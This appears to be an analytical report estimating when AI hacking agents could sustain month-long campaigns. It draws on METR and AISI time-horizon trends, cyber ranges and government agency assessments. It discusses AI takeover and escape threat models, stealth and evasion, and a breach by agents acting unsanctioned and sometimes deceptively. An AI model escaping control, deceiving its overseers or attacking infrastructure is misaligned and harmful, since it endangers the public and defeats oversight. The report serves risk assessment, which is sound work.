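Testers begin by timing people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of its tasks, and measures the length of those tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length. The horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. AISI calculates its hacking horizon the same way from its narrow suite, then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of each period to get a doubling time.

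The estimate depends heavily on the choice of success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The first figure is about ten times the second, or 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every 4.2 months, it would take about 14 months for a model to reach 80% success on tasks that Opus 4.6 completes 50% of the time.

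A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks of that length vary widely. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

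### The published doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Others have made similar estimates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes work from June 2025 that used five public sets of hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study, by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, that involved ten professional security experts. METR (2026) gives a doubling time for software tasks, and AISI has calculated its own from METR's data.

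| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | – | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
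| AISI's reading of METR's data | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The estimates that cover only recent years mostly agree, which is some evidence that progress is this fast. But Peters and Lyptus Research both used METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect all of these estimates.

Horizons measured on different sets of tasks cannot be joined into one trend. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, and Lyptus found about 3 hours for two models released in February 2026. Joining these figures would mean that horizons doubled every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference between the two horizons probably comes from the tasks and how the models were tested, since Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task.

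### How uncertain the trend is

AISI's longest time horizon estimates rely on only six tasks of 8 to 12 hours, for which it has few human timings. Because the best models solve nearly all six, the suite can't show how quickly their reliability would fall on longer tasks, which matters for a campaign of several weeks.

AISI tested whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check doesn't cover the choice of tasks, which can matter more. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizons it estimated for the same models also changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5.

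METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In May 2026, it added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page showed no later update when Metavert read the data on 6 October. Estimates are imprecise even below 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a width of 3.5 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the current pace.

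The newest evidence of how fast the gap is closing comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which don't produce a time horizon. No publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy in all 11 runs it finished. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

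Once a model succeeds every time, its speed and cost can still show improvement. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, cost roughly 40% as much and took a little over a third as long. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. But "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy differ in too many ways to calculate a doubling time from them.

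### Extrapolating to a four-week campaign

All the takeover scenarios require an AI to pursue a plan for weeks. Four working weeks come to 160 hours of an expert's time. Going from AISI's 12-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks takes log2(160/12), or about 3.7 doublings. At 4.2, 4.7 or 8 months per doubling, this would take about 16, 18 or 30 months. Counting from April 2026, when AISI reported on Mythos Preview, AI would reach 160-hour tasks in August 2027, October 2027 or October 2028.

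The starting point is debatable. AISI has put the best models' 80% horizon at about 2 hours under its usual token limit, but a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour attack on "The Last Ones" in between 50% and 80% of attempts.

| Starting length | Doublings to 160 hours | Months at 4.2 per doubling | Months at 4.7 | Months at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6.3 | 27 | 30 | 51 |
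| 12 hours | 3.7 | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| 20 hours | 3.0 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Depending on these choices, models would reach 160 hours between mid-2027 and mid-2030. The date would be even earlier if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 began a faster trend. Starting from 12 hours, with a doubling time of three months, models would reach 160 hours in about 11 months.

### Why the date applies only to a test score

The date is for a 160-hour exercise that, like AISI's, has a planted weakness and no defenders. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would also have to get initial access and avoid or outpace a security team. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a campaign against a live company is among the messiest kinds of hacking.

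An 80% success rate may also be too low, since an AI that needed ten independent campaigns to succeed would succeed in all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

Horizons do not measure most of the seven requirements. The abilities those requirements call for are improving at different speeds, and a scenario that needs all of them is not possible until the slowest has improved enough. On ExploitBench, the best result rose from 18 of 41 flaws to all 41 between May and September 2026. Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51%. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" came in May, at a rate of three in ten, which is too little data to show a trend.

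The gap could also close sooner than the extrapolation implies. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a team could split them up. Much of a month-long intrusion may consist of waiting and short jobs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face linked their work through notes. If the longest indivisible part took an expert 40 hours, models would need 1.7 more doublings from 12 hours, or about 7 to 8 months at the faster rates. Nobody has measured how far real campaigns can be split up this way.

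### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would close the gap later than the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

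Other estimates are close to AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

It is less clear that the lag is still shrinking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes it as "real but narrowing", partly because Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. But UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws far enough to run commands, while the best models did so for an average of 20. Barry's figure for a newer GLM model is also at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

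The lag matters because a developer loses most of its safeguards once other people have downloaded a model. The developer can no longer monitor or recall the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. The escape scenario also becomes easier, since a hostile open-weight model would not have to get its weights out undetected. It would still need suitable hardware, but running costs may be low. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model did much worse than the other two.

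AISI also tested the closed models without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. An attacker might therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from the public version of a stronger closed model.

Peter Haigh of NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the ability shown on Zero Energy, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives a similar estimate of January to April 2027.

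### Defenders with the same models

The skill a takeover requires can also rise, because defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's programme for this is Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's is Daybreak. An earlier OpenAI agent, Aardvark, searches a project's code for flaws and proposes patches. By December 2025 it had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

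Defenders who get the best closed models early have a lead over attackers who rely on open-weight ones. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months means that the defenders' model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the attackers' model can. This lead helps only if defenders install the fixes before it runs out.

Producing and installing fixes is much slower than finding flaws, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos Preview showed. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) reports Mandiant's finding that the median time to exploit a flaw has fallen to about minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically began using the flaw a week before its patch came out. The figure covers only flaws that attackers did use, so it doesn't mean that patching is pointless, but organisations also need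 other defences for the days when no patch exists.

Security teams also have less time to respond to a small break-in before it becomes a serious one. The median time between criminals first getting into a network and handing it over to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, in which the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the change does not depend on AI.

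Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly. Power and water utilities will find this particularly hard, because they patch slowly and some of their old control equipment no longer gets patches. AI may find flaws in that equipment that nobody can fix.

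Suppose attackers and defenders find the same flaw on the same day, and the attackers have a working exploit a day later. An office that installs the patch three days after the discovery is exposed for two days, while a plant that waits 90 days for a planned stop is exposed for 89. Better models on both sides don't shorten either wait. A plant that could stop only once a year would wait six months on average, long enough to use up most or all of the defenders' lead over open-weight models. Disconnecting old equipment from other networks would protect it better, but operators may need those connections to run the plant.

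### The case for a closing gap and the case for a stable one

The gap may be closing because attackers' abilities are improving over months, while much of the equipment they would attack changes over years. Even if the best-run companies keep up, an AI can attack the operators that don't. Cheaper agents also weaken two of the defenders' advantages listed in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025): attacks take time, and defenders outnumber attackers. An AI can work quickly and run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows.

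The argument that the gap will remain stable relies on defenders' advantages that better models do not remove. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can recover after an attack, while attackers have to get past every layer of protection. Attackers usually benefit from needing only one success, but that hardly helps an AI trying to seize a country. If stealth keeps improving as slowly as the evasion scores suggest, longer time horizons might mostly produce agents that can plan month-long attacks but are detected early on.

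Current evidence suggests that the gap is closing at operators with old or neglected equipment. For well-run operators, there is too little evidence to tell whether it is closing, since AISI has not yet published results from a range with active defenders. AISI plans to test Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. Repeating such tests with a security team on duty would provide a first measure of how fast models are improving at breaking into defended networks.

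## Checking the estimate against government cyber agencies

Government cyber agencies already see attackers using AI against networks that people are defending, a situation AISI has yet to test. They investigate real break-ins, and some also have intelligence on what foreign states are doing. Their judgments are therefore a useful check on an estimate built from published tests, but only for the questions the agencies were trying to answer.

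### How to read an official assessment

The most detailed official forecast is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

NCSC's access to secret intelligence makes its forecast more informative but harder to check. The agency may know of attacks that never became public, but readers can't tell which of its judgments rest on that knowledge and which on public news reports. Intelligence is also better at showing what hostile states are doing than what a new AI model can do, and AISI's tests are a better source on the latter.

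The probability words have fixed meanings on a common scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely", for example, means roughly 25 to 35%, so an agency that calls ten things unlikely should expect about three of them to happen.

| NCSC's judgment for the period to 2027 | Wording | Rough probability | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95–100% | Borne out, at least for frequency |
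| More states and criminals get AI hacking tools | Highly likely | 80–90% | Borne out |
| AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | 80–90% | Borne out in the attacks NCSC has seen |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Unclear |
| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks that run from start to finish | Unlikely | 25–35% | Debatable |
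| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | Up to 5% | Has not happened |

The forecast about critical systems is hard to score because it depends on whether defences lag, and the evidence on that is mixed. The British government has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in its own systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But about 28% of the government's technology is old equipment or software, according to a government figure on the website of the trade body techUK.

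NCSC was also forecasting what human attackers would do with AI, so its assessment tells us more about what AI can't do alone than about what it can. If a skilled team using a model can't carry out an attack, the model probably can't do it alone either, but it might also fail alone at attacks the team can carry out. We can't infer the model's limits from the team's failure when the AI has something the team lacks, such as access to its developer's network or a stronger model that nobody outside the company can use.

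### The "unlikely" attack

NCSC expected advanced attacks to require skilled people until 2027. Whether that forecast has already proved wrong depends on what counts as "fully automated" and "advanced".

The ARTEX and Cairn campaigns don't qualify, because people chose the targets and the methods were mostly ordinary. OpenAI's models took over AISI's Zero Energy range on their own and with new techniques, but no security team was defending it. The Hugging Face breach comes closest, since no person directed the agents, but they relied partly on exposed credentials and OpenAI's computing power. Also, NCSC was forecasting what attackers would develop, and nobody had built these agents to attack Hugging Face.

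The forecast has therefore held so far if read literally, but NCSC's reason for it, that attackers would still need skilled people, has become much weaker. The forecast may soon be proved wrong, since Google predicted in November that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would arrive within three to six months, or between February and May 2027. It is unclear from NCSC's wording whether its forecast covers 2027.

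NCSC was less accurate in expecting AI to help hacktivists and novice criminals mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. A year later, a single hacktivist using Claude got into at least 14 organisations, some of them through a previously undocumented flaw. The FBI's November alert described ARTEX as letting people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. According to The Vanguard USA, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. That figure counts installations rather than attackers or victims, but it suggests that such tools had spread widely within four months of ARTEX's release.

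The NCSC also expected that only highly capable states, with their own data and expertise, would get the most out of AI, and that most other groups would adapt existing models. But Russian state hackers have been adapting existing models too, retraining open-source ones instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely". Its forecast covered up to 32 months. Over that period, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow 16-fold if it doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, and more than 100-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated. Few judgments about what attackers need people for could be reliable across that range.

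### NCSC's new forecasts

On 3 November 2026, NCSC published its annual review and a report on AI threats to 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says only "likely". On the official scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%. Infosecurity Magazine's version is probably the accurate one, since it quotes the phrase directly.

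Even the stronger version requires much less than a takeover scenario does. Ransomware that locked a hospital's appointment system would fulfil the forecast, even if the attackers controlled no equipment. A second forecast is closer to the scenarios because it concerns many operators. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale. These would still be broad attacks on neglected systems, and they need not cause any physical effect that the attackers chose.

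According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, NCSC also reviewed 337 incidents it had handled and found that AI had not made a new class of attack possible in any of the real attacks where NCSC observed it. Most successful attackers used familiar weaknesses, such as flaws with an available patch.

### CISA's alert and the advice from other countries

The American agency CISA reached a similar conclusion on 30 November, after responding to many incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk reports that CISA judged that the frameworks let attackers work faster, try more routes into each organisation and attack more organisations, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

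CISA did not say how many incidents there were or name the agencies. An incident can be anything from an attempt that defenders stopped to a serious break-in, so the alert shows that such attacks reach important organisations but not how often they succeed. CISA's judgment about vulnerabilities is too sweeping if taken literally, because the hacktivist who exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw also used PentAGI, one of the frameworks CISA lists. The judgment still matches NCSC's findings as a description of the typical attack.

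The Irish and Swiss cyber security centres assume the same kind of attacker in their advice. Help Net Security reports that the Swiss centre recommends regular penetration tests, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The Irish centre recommends limiting account creation, watching for automated scanning and setting decoys. It calls the frameworks' tendency to put speed before stealth "current", which allows for the possibility that it will change. The Cloud Security Alliance has already warned that defenders will have to keep adapting their decoys as the frameworks improve.

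The agencies sound more alarmed about the future. In June, the heads of six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that the best models would exceed the industry's expectations within months, and wrote that AI was making threats more sophisticated as well as increasing their speed and scale. CISA's acting director signed the statement, but five months later his agency reported no change in techniques.

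The June statement was partly about future models, while the November alert was about tools that attackers were already using. The signatories of the June statement were also urging company boards to act, and they gave no probabilities for their claims. Their statement is better evidence of the agencies' worry than of any particular level of AI ability.

New Zealand's cyber agency focuses on a different danger than CISA does. NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (April 2026) stresses that advanced models can discover new vulnerabilities, which attackers can then exploit. This warning fits the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra better than CISA's description does, because it concerns what the best models can do.

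### Where agencies and testers disagree

According to both the agencies' reports and the test results, attackers with AI can break into many poorly protected organisations, mostly in familiar ways, while people still choose the targets. Both also show that old industrial equipment is especially exposed. None of the official findings suggests that AI attackers have been taking control of well-defended plants. Such findings would have meant that the estimate from published tests was badly wrong.

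The clearest disagreement is about new techniques. AISI and OpenAI have watched models invent methods and find unknown flaws, while NCSC and CISA see almost none of this in real attacks. One reason is that attackers mostly use cheaper models than the best ones. If those models are four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for open-weight models, the incidents that agencies see reflect what the best models could do four to seven months earlier. The lag would be longer if attackers choose models for price.

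Attackers also have little reason to use a new technique when an old password works, so the lack of novel attacks is weak evidence that AI can't carry them out. It is better evidence that familiar methods still get past the defences, since attackers would otherwise have to try something else.

Like Mandiant's dwell times, the agencies' figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed. This matters especially for stealth, where tests also provide little evidence, so agreement between the tests and the agencies' figures is not very reassuring.

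NCSC and CISA may also have a reason to emphasise continuity. Their main advice is to install patches, use strong authentication and limit access, and organisations are more likely to follow it if they believe it still works against AI. The incident data supports the advice, so this possible motive warrants some caution about the agencies' emphasis but not doubt about their findings.

### An AI acting for itself

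All these assessments mainly treat AI as a tool that people use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separately considers the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded in February that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found no reported case of an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Both conclusions predate Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach, so while they are good evidence about AI systems at the start of 2026, they are much weaker evidence about current ones.

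After the incidents of that summer, agencies began to address AI that acts without instructions. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, called the models' unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive actions a serious reminder of the risks, and said that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. NCSC also advised organisations to confine their agents and be able to halt them immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Neither the statement nor the advice included an estimate of the damage such an agent could do.

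Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, went a little further. He said that autonomous agents might increasingly carry out large cyberattacks in place of people, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*. He was speaking on a conference panel, so this is not an official forecast. It also doesn't imply that AI would pursue its own goals, because an agent can carry out an attack on somebody's behalf.

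The British government has started to prepare for that possibility. It thinks serious incidents involving autonomous agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than its emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. In October it announced plans to amend a cyber security bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new powers, timetable or obligations for AI developers. The Budget later that month included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

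These plans show that the government takes the risk seriously enough to fund a response, but they include no estimate of how likely an AI is to seize infrastructure or how close current systems are to being able to. The lack of an official estimate could mean that the agencies consider the scenario remote, have no good method for assessing it, or think it is someone else's job. NCSC's 2025 assessment was explicitly about the use of AI in intrusions, so its omission of AI with goals of its own is weak evidence about the risk.

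Silence from government cyber agencies is better evidence about whether an AI has carried out an attack than about whether one could. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI acting alone has already blacked out a town, and an 80% chance that an agency would have reported it by now if it had happened. If no agency has reported one, the chance falls to about 2% (0.02/0.92). But if an AI is able to cause a blackout and has never done so, agencies have no incident to report, so their silence is not evidence against an unused ability.

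Even when an agency reports on events, it can only report what investigators recognise. If OpenAI had not traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, an agency might have recorded it in official statistics as the work of an unknown human group.
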